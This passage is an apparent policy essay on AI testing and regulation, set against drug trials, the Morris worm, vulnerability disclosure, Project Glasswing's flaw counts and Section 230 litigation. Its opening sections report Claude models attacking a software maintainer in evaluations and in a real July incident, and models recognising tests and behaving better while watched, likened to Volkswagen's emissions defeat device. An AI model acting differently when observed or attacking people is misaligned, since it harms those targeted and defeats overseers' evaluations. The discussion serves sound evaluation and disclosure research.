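| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult. It might score worse in an easier exercise, or if it were better at hacking.

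### When the model recognises the test

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often, but they much more often raised the possibility that they were in a test of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models may have recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

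Suppose a model attacks in 10 percent of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2 percent of runs, researchers will measure an attack rate of 9.8 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but suspects a test in 90 percent of runs, they will measure 1 percent. Both models will still attack equally often in ordinary use if neither suspects a test there.

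Researchers could try to correct for this by counting only the runs in which the model didn't mention a test. But models don't always write down that they suspect one. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers examined the internal workings of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found that it suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts without writing this in its reasoning.

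Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fake. A model that treats the setting as fake might attack a maintainer it would leave alone in a real one. AISI still advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously in such cases. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated when they were real people.

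The comparison with drugs is weakest here because flecainide can't detect that it is being tested, while an AI system might. Patients and doctors know they are in a trial, and their expectations can affect the results, so the CAST researchers didn't tell them who was getting the placebo. With AI, researchers would have to hide the test from the system itself. Diesel cars are a closer comparison. Volkswagen installed software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them, and researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road.

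Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. In an October review for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. If they are right, the main reason for reassurance will weaken as the models become more capable, even if every test score stays the same.

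### Why the tests are still worth having

After thalidomide, regulators asked for better trials. Kaur argues that AI evaluators should likewise work out which claims a test can support. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts. This result multiplies the odds that its failure rate is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent by about 14, but it multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent by only 1.3. A modest benchmark can therefore provide good evidence about common failures if the prompts resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently during tests. For rare catastrophes, the limits are the same as in the Vioxx calculations.

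Bad test results are often more useful than good ones. A model that attacks a stranger in a simulation shows it can produce that behaviour, but one that doesn't attack may have lacked the opportunity or recognised the test. Drug companies use surrogates similarly in mid-stage trials. An HIV drug that doesn't lower the amount of virus isn't worth a larger trial, but a drug that lowers it still needs one. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes this kind of staged testing for medical AI.

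Developers can also check whether their tests predict real results. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, points out that once a company releases changes based on a test alone, it stops learning whether the test still works. To keep checking, the company can pick some of those changes at random and try them on a sample of users, with a comparison group. Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 past experiments by the website Upworthy. The test scores predicted the real results so weakly that, under this method, a live experiment was warranted every time.

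Randomized trials suit harms that are common and reversible, such as unhelpful medical answers. CAST was ethical because doctors believed the drugs might save lives, and the researchers could stop the trial when deaths rose. A developer that suspects its model could help someone build a biological weapon can't test this by giving the model to a random half of its users and counting the attacks.

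## The Morris worm and the reporting of software flaws

Drug companies run most of the tests on their own products. Software companies test theirs too, but outsiders find many of the most serious flaws. For years, nobody had agreed what outsiders should do with the flaws they found. The industry began to work this out after the Morris worm accident in 1988.

### The worm and the first emergency team

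On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It exploited flaws in common network software and guessed weak passwords. It didn't delete anything, but Morris had misjudged how fast it would spread. A copy that reached an already infected computer was normally meant to stop. Morris worried that administrators would fake the sign of infection to keep the worm out, so he made one copy in seven keep running anyway. Soon many computers were running so many copies that they became unusable.

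Newspapers reported that the worm had infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later wrote that someone had guessed the size of the internet and the percentage infected.

Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and had the first fixes ready within a day. Distributing them was harder, because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. On the first night, another friend of Morris had anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm, but they reached almost nobody in time.

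In 1990 Morris became the first person a jury convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against unauthorised access to computers. The judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Within weeks of the worm, the Pentagon's research agency funded a permanent emergency team, now called the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who found a flaw or suffered an attack could call CERT, which would find the right experts and warn the companies affected.

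### From secrecy to deadlines

At first, CERT passed reports of flaws to software vendors and published a warning only when a fix was ready. This kept flaws from attackers, but vendors had little reason to hurry while their customers knew nothing. Researchers complained that some flaws stayed open for months or years. From 1993, many of them published their findings on a mailing list called Bugtraq, often with working attack code. This practice, called full disclosure, embarrassed vendors into acting, but it also gave any subscriber the means to attack. Scott Culp of Microsoft called it "information anarchy" in 2001, after several worms had used published flaws.

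The compromise was to give vendors a deadline. In 2000 CERT announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not the vendor had repaired it. Project Zero, a Google team that has searched for flaws in widely used software since 2014, chose a deadline of 90 days.

People also needed a way to tell whether they were discussing the same flaw, because each security tool used its own names for flaws. In 1999 the non-profit MITRE began the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known flaw a number. The list depends on US government money, which nearly ran out in 2025. A June issue of the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) described a proposed law that would place the list permanently in the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

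Researchers still risked being taken to court. In 2005 Cisco sued Michael Lynn, who had given a conference talk about a flaw in its routers. Many companies now offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the law used to convict Morris. Some companies also pay for reports of flaws, as Netscape began doing for its browser in 1995.

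### One flaw, step by step

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out what the company will do from January 2027 when its models find flaws in other people's software. The steps are fairly typical, though the deadlines are short. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 one of its researchers confirms a serious flaw in an open-source program for viewing images. Anyone may read and change the program's code, and the maintainers of such programs are often volunteers.

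1. **1 March.** The researcher privately sends the maintainers a report, with a suggested repair if possible.
2. **The next days.** The maintainers try to reproduce the fault. If it is real, they judge how severe it is and ask for a CVE number. Anthropic generally accepts their judgment of severity.
3. **16 March.** If nobody has answered, Anthropic asks an outside coordinator for help.
4. **31 March.** The 30-day deadline expires. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days.
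5. **10 April.** The maintainers release a repaired version, known as a patch, and users start installing it.
6. **10 May.** Anthropic publishes the full technical details.

If attackers were already using the flaw, the deadline would be seven days. The wait after the patch is needed because a repair protects only the people who have installed it, and attackers can compare the old version with the new one to work out what the flaw was.

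### Does publication make vendors faster?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested whether vendors patch flaws sooner once they are public in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, a company that published flaws. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to patch an unpatched flaw if it was public. For example, if vendors have a 1 percent chance each day of patching a secret flaw, 55 percent of secret flaws will still be unpatched after 60 days. If making the flaws public raises that chance to 2.5 percent, 22 percent will still be unpatched.

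Some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws that became public, since flaws were not chosen for publication at random. The study also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner and that open-source vendors patched faster than others.

Project Zero's early figures looked even better. Google (2015) reported that vendors had met the 90-day deadline for 85 percent of the team's repaired flaws, and for 95 percent of those both reported and repaired since 1 October 2014. The second figure is biased upward because that period had lasted only about four and a half months, so it could not include a flaw that took six months to repair.

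The later record is more useful because it includes failures. Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 flaws since February 2015. Vendors repaired 1,629 (85 percent) within the 90-day deadline and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, and the team published the other 60 without a patch. Vendors can evidently meet such a deadline, but there's no comparison group to show how long they would have taken without one.

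### Building the same system for AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes extending this system to AI. It recommends standard reports for AI flaws and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. It also recommends that developers accept reports about a wide range of flaws and offer researchers a safe harbour. Finally, it calls for better ways to pass a report on to everyone it affects, as CERT does for software.

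The second proposal, in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is a working tool. The paper compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Most asked for a model's name but not its exact version or how the user had accessed it. Developers need both details to reproduce a fault. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models had repeatedly asked the team where to report it, and they often had to fill in a different form for each company.

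FLARE-AI replaces these with one form. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Other reporters answer six to 30 questions. They can then send the same report, in a format that computers can process, to any of dozens of developers, public agencies and databases.

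Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but have yet to measure whether the reporting form leads to more reports or quicker repairs. The form mainly helps deliver reports and doesn't pressure companies to act on them. Software vendors learned to act on reports partly because researchers would publish the flaws after a deadline.

### Why AI flaws are harder to repair

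The maintainers of the image viewer can change the faulty lines and check that the file that used to crash it no longer does. An AI model that gives dangerous advice has no faulty line to change. Its developer can add a filter or train the model to refuse, but a reworded request may still get through, and the training may also make the model refuse a doctor with a good reason to ask. It is therefore hard to say whether the developer has met a 90-day deadline.

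Some attacks also work on many AI models. Software has a similar problem when hundreds of products contain the same piece of code, but one patch can repair them all. AI developers each have to change their own models, and the first to publish the flaw may expose the rest. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors. Publishing a flaw in an open-weight model may permanently expose the copies that people have already downloaded.

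The severity of an AI flaw is harder to agree on than that of a software flaw. Textbook chemistry that gets past a model's safeguards looks alarming but may give an attacker nothing new. A slight political bias hardly matters in one conversation, but it might across a hundred million. Anthropic (2024) avoided some of this difficulty when it offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many topics. To qualify, a method had to get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Researchers therefore knew what they had to show, but the test covered only the dangers in those questions.

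Many AI harms aren't security flaws. A chatbot may encourage a user's delusions without any attacker's involvement. Google's bounty programme recognises four kinds of attack through a model's instructions but accepts reports of only three, and it sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. A programme limited to security would have missed most of the incidents that Piao, Li and Woods examined. Incident-reporting laws cover some of these harms, but usually only after something has gone wrong, whereas people can report a flaw before anyone is hurt.

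### Cathedral and the limits of safe harbour

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported to Anthropic's bug bounty programme that it had entered some of the company's business systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff had tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages, but not source code or model parameters. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of this activity before Cathedral's report, and that it had shut off the access the same day.

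Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum, as is normal in the industry, according to Inc. Russia, which summarised reporting by the Washington Post. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without a record of what the agents opened. Both companies also had a reason to prefer their own version, because Cathedral sells security services to the US government and Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public.

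The case also exposed a gap, regardless of who was right. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* doesn't cover its suppliers' systems, and tells researchers to follow those companies' rules instead. That is reasonable, since Anthropic can't authorise anyone to break into another company's software. But real attackers will ignore that limit, and in this case the way in was through suppliers' software.

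The bounty terms on HackerOne, the website that hosts the programme, add to the difficulty by requiring a working demonstration of every flaw. Anthropic can also reject theoretical or false reports written by AI. A researcher therefore has to go far enough to prove the flaw without breaking the rules, and Anthropic judges both. A duty to disclose everything would be hard to meet without complete logs, because AI agents may open thousands of files, whereas a person working by hand can probably remember which ones they opened.

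### Two counts of Project Glasswing

AI is also straining the system for reporting ordinary software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. By May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress.

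In October Anthropic said its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to the broadcaster CNA. Anthropic had surveyed only some of the partners and expected the true effect to be at least five times larger. A month later VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that 217 of 37,966 findings had been marked as fixed. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws.

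These figures count different things. The 129,000 are flaws that partners say they have verified, whether or not anyone has fixed them. Many partners were checking their own products, and as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, Anthropic's public records don't include flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. The 37,966 come from Anthropic's separate scanning of open-source software. They include every suspected flaw that its models produced, before anyone checked it. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

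| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by a model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had confirmed some flaws that nobody had yet reported, and 3,225 of the reports had gone to maintainers without the firms' independent check. VulnCheck's 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 figure includes every reported flaw that maintainers had since patched, even if they never answered the report.

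Dividing 217 by 37,966 greatly understates how often maintainers act, because they can't repair a flaw that nobody has told them about. Dividing 629 by 5,087 instead gives about one in eight. That is still low, but more than half of the ledger's entries had appeared since early September, so many of the reports were probably recent.

VulnCheck's doubts about the quality of the findings are better supported. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings were real, but the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. The 94.2 percent also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* cites the software company Echo as saying that an earlier batch sent for review was unlikely to be a random sample. If the firms received the most promising findings, the rest may be considerably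 worse.

The models also tended to overstate the severity of flaws. Of 27 early findings with CVE numbers, Mythos had rated eight as critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and review by maintainers. In one case the maintainers chose the lowest category because an attacker would already have needed privileged access.

In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans, with reports that no person had reviewed. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that Anthropic's capacity to check findings was the bottleneck. The service moves that work to the maintainers who sign up. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which looks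 after widely used encryption software, was much happier with the reports, which he said were as good as those from people and sometimes better, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Professional testers checked 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical, and judged 85 ready to report, 11 duplicates and one wrong.

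In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to having to take Anthropic's word for its results, complaining that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company wouldn't release details. The ledger partly addresses this objection. For each listed finding, Anthropic publishes a string of characters calculated from the full report. The string doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the report is public, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the report. The partners' 129,000 flaws have no such record. According to Quartz (2026), the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme until May.

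### Shrinking deadlines

A long deadline makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that people now independently find the same flaw more often, because if one AI model can find it, another probably can too. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for those of high or critical severity, and to 45 for the rest.

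Project Zero is moving more gradually. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team's 90-day limit would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Willis (2021) had introduced a rule giving users an extra 30 days to install a patch before the team published the details. The team has now dropped that rule because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45.

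Suppose an attacker has a 2 percent chance each month of finding a particular flaw. Over three months, the chance is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20 percent, the three-month chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. A 30-day deadline would reduce that to 20 percent if the maintainers finish in time. If they don't, publication will reveal an unpatched flaw to every attacker. The shorter deadline therefore helps only if it makes repairs much faster.

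The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried about this, and also feared that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible, or would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers were eventually "just going to burn out and give up".

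The two policies also treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't affect the deadline, because a severe flaw is no easier for attackers to find than a minor one. But a severe flaw does more damage if they find it, which is a good argument for Anthropic's shorter limit. However, that approach requires somebody to rate the flaw correctly, and Mythos often rated flaws too high.

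Details of some flaws are also leaking before disclosure deadlines expire. Hackaday reported that in October and November 2026, details of serious flaws in the programming languages PHP and Java leaked early, and developers had to rush out repairs. In June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had founded Akrites, a shared response team for important open-source projects, according to a July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). Such a team could relieve volunteers of some of the work. To cope with what they call an "avalanche" of reports, the maintainers of curl have since 26 October accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can read them too.

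## Section 230 and the decision to let the internet grow first

Software flaws are faults in a company's own product, but much of what a website shows comes from its users. In the 1990s, American courts disagreed about when the company was liable for that content.

### From CompuServe to the 1997 framework

In 1991 a federal judge in New York ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a newsletter that had allegedly defamed a competitor. CompuServe hadn't checked the newsletter before carrying it, so the judge treated it like a bookshop, which is liable for a libellous book only if it knows or should know what the book contains. In 1995 a New York state court ruled against CompuServe's rival Prodigy. An anonymous user on a Prodigy message board had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, a crime to which the firm's heads later pleaded guilty. Because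 Prodigy removed offensive posts, the court considered it a publisher, responsible for its boards as a newspaper is for its pages.

After these rulings, a company was safer if it didn't moderate at all. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to change this, and it became law in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. Its main rule is that nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A second rule protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. National Law Review's *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* explains that the main protection ends where the company is even partly responsible for creating the content. That protection also doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property.

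Suppose a diner falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant poisoned her. The restaurant can sue the diner but not the site. If the site's own staff wrote the review, the restaurant can sue the site.

In 1997 a federal appeals court read the law very broadly. An anonymous America Online user had posted fake advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number as the contact. Zeran received death threats and complained to the company, but more posts appeared. The court ruled that Section 230 protected America Online even after it knew about the posts, a protection that a bookshop would not have had.

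That July the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade and keep any necessary rules simple and minimal. The administration still restricted the export of encryption, however. On privacy, it preferred industry self-regulation but warned that the government might have to step in if this failed. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect the data of children under 13, but it never passed a general privacy law.

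The framework thus discouraged rules that apply before a service launches, and Section 230 removed much of the threat of lawsuits afterwards.

### Why small websites depended on it

The founders of YouTube and Wikipedia could not have checked everything their users uploaded. Without Section 230, they would have needed lawyers almost immediately to handle legal claims over those uploads.

In *section 230*, Masnick and Beadon (2026) consider early dismissal the law's main benefit because lawsuits are expensive even for a website that wins them. Suppose a forum receives 10 million posts a year, and one in a million leads to a groundless lawsuit. If judges dismiss all ten cases early, and each costs the forum $50,000, it pays $500,000. If each case continues until lawyers have collected documents and questioned witnesses, at a cost of $500,000, the forum pays $5 million even if it wins them all.

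A federal appeals court weakened that benefit in August 2026 by ruling that Section 230 is a defence against liability rather than an immunity from being sued. As a result, a company that fails to get a case dismissed can't immediately appeal. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) objects that both large and small services will have to fight long and expensive cases.

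Section 230 also protects speech that powerful people dislike. A company that risks a lawsuit over every complaint will tend to delete whatever anyone complains about, including true accusations. Stratton Oakmont could have used the threat of a lawsuit to silence its critics.

It is harder to show that the law made the American internet industry successful. From 2000 the European Union gave websites weaker protection, which they could lose if they knew about illegal content and left it up. The largest services came mostly from the United States, but the country also had plentiful venture capital and a large home market, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of liability law.

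### Children, data and locked-out researchers

Critics of the 1990s approach mostly blame it for what governments failed to do. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point to concentrated markets, secretive companies and widespread commercial surveillance. Repealing Section 230 would do little about these problems, because a company can collect too much data or buy up its rivals without publishing anything. The remedies would be privacy and competition laws.

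Outsiders also had no right to study the companies. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, describes how platforms gave researchers access and later withdrew it. In 2017, when platforms were starting to share internal data with researchers, Belli co-founded a team at Twitter that studied the ethics of the company's algorithms. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to monitor both platforms.

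The EU's Digital Services Act gave researchers a legal right to access internal data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator and explain which risk to society they are studying. If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide the data, though it can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security. A platform can no longer end a study because it dislikes the results, though the Act doesn't guarantee that researchers will find any harm.

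### How strong is the evidence on young users?

Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough* that social media is not reasonably safe for children and adolescents. They draw on seven kinds of evidence, including surveys, companies' internal documents and experiments.

The experiments are the most useful for establishing cause. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials in which some of the 1,491 participants reduced or stopped their social media use. Their depression symptoms fell by a modest 0.25 standard deviations compared with the control groups (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41). Unlike patients in a drug trial, the participants knew which group they were in, and some may have felt better because they expected to. The trials could also have underestimated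 the harm, because when only one teenager leaves Instagram, their friends still organise things there.

Natural experiments avoid some of these problems. One compared American colleges that got Facebook early with colleges that got it later. *The consequences of abuse, neglect and cyber-bullying* cites this and several European studies of the spread of broadband, and concludes that they seem to settle the question of cause. That conclusion is too strong, because Facebook then had no endless feed of short videos and its users were older than the children in the current debate.

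Other research finds very little harm. *Connected but at Risk* cites large analyses in which the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), which contains Haidt and Rausch's chapter, also notes that in much of the world young people use social media just as much, but their happiness has not fallen relative to adults'. It finds that moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction six times larger than that associated with moving from high to low social media use.

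A small average effect can still matter. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) describes a disagreement over an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which many scholars would call trivial. Suppose symptoms of depression follow a bell curve and 10 percent of teenagers have enough of them to need treatment. If social media worsens everyone's symptoms by 0.09 standard deviations, the share rises to about 11.7 percent. In a population of 10 million teenagers, about 170,000 more would need treatment.

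The evidence that social media does some harm to at least some users is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused most of the decline in young people's mental health. A jury in 2026 found the evidence sufficient.

### The trials of 2026

On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman who had used their apps compulsively since childhood. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that her lawyers focused on how the companies had designed the apps rather than on what she had seen there. This approach was meant to get around Section 230, because the design is the companies' own work. Meta replied that she was addicted to other people's content, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta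 appealed in July.

The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. In August, a judge there ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). In October, a judge in a separate New Mexico case about data privacy imposed a $25 billion penalty. Meta said it would appeal.

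Plaintiffs settled or dropped their claims in most of the other cases that courts had chosen for early trials. Reuters' *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit* reports that four companies paid a rural district about $27 million, and that more than 5,700 cases were still pending in California's state and federal courts. The second Los Angeles trial ended before opening statements when Meta and then Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled with two teenagers. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view.

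The largest settlement came on 26 August, in the second week of the trial in a case brought by state attorneys general. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta must make to its apps. Users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Meta will also share data with a new research foundation if users consent, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*.

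NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) notes that Meta had earned about $16 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, the maximum payment equals about ten days' profit a year. The required changes probably matter more, and a law professor told NPR that some would have been hard to get through a legislature. But the changes came late. A girl who joined Instagram at 13 when it launched in 2010 was about 28 when the Los Angeles jury gave its verdict.

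### Who answers for a chatbot's words?

Section 230 protects companies from liability for information that somebody else provided. A chatbot's answer usually combines a user's question with text that the company's model generates, so the company seems at least partly responsible for creating it. Sam Altman told the 2023 Senate hearing that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for AI.

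In March 2026 a federal judge considered this question in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about advertisements for an investment fraud. The plaintiffs said that the fraudsters had used Meta's AI tool to write some of the false promises. Assuming that this was true, the judge ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta, because its tool had produced the words. In a similar case where the plaintiffs complained instead that Meta's algorithm spread the advertisements, the court accepted the Section 230 defence. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) suggests distinguishing new text from text that a model repeats word for word. A developer may have a defence if its chatbot quotes a customer's false review of a restaurant, but probably not if the chatbot invents a food poisoning case.

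The *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost anyway, because federal securities law blocked their claims. A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to prove that the company broke some other law and caused the harm. In a Florida case over a boy's suicide, a judge let the family's claims against a chatbot company proceed because they concerned defects in the product, such as the lack of an age check, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*.

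On 14 October 2026, eight states separately sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged users to harm themselves or others. They are seeking penalties and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. Suing over OpenAI's own statements about safety is a sensible way to avoid Section 230, since nobody else provided those statements.

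OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) also reports the company's claim that 90 percent of teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, developing skills or productivity. The other 10 percent use it for something else, and the lawsuits are mostly about such uses. OpenAI says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

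### Should AI get the same start?

Belli thinks governments are repeating with AI the mistake they made with social media. Companies again run their own safety tests, choose the methods and ask the public to trust the results. Outsiders can see even less data than before, because researchers can collect public posts, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Users tell chatbots directly what social media companies had to guess from their clicks. AI is also spreading faster than social media did. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, while Instagram took two and a half years.

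Programmers call the extra work that shortcuts create later "technical debt". Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the government similarly builds up "regulatory debt" when it controls new technology with laws written for other purposes. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency responsible for safety tests, competition and data protection. These problems are connected, as they say, but tying AI safety to data protection could delay both, because Congress has failed for decades to pass a general privacy law.

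Others want to repeat the approach of the 1990s. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, has long recommended the 1997 framework as a model for AI. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes the industry's related complaint that 50 sets of state rules would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. That complaint is a better argument for a single national law than for no law.

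The stronger argument for light rules is that small companies, whether they run a forum or build a homework helper on another firm's model, can't afford a long lawsuit. But frontier developers are among the richest companies in the world, and a rule can exempt small companies, as New York's does.

AI is also starting from a different legal position than social media did. California's reporting law took effect about three years after ChatGPT's release, and courts seem unlikely to give developers full protection from liability for what their models write. A country that keeps developers liable can manage with fewer rules before release, at least for harms that lawsuits can deal with.

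### What lawsuits can't reach

Lawsuits work well for harms that have an identifiable victim, a traceable cause and a defendant who can pay. Some chatbot cases meet these conditions fairly well. If a man dies after months of talking to a chatbot, his family may have the full transcript, which is much better evidence than a social media feed that nobody saved.

Widespread but small effects are harder to prove in court. In the earlier example, 117 teenagers in every thousand needed treatment, 17 of them because of social media. If any one of the 117 sues, the chance that social media is the reason they needed treatment is about 15 percent. Civil courts generally require more than 50 percent, so without other evidence all 117 would lose, including the 17 with a good claim. States can avoid this problem by suing over deception, since they don't have to prove what made each teenager ill.

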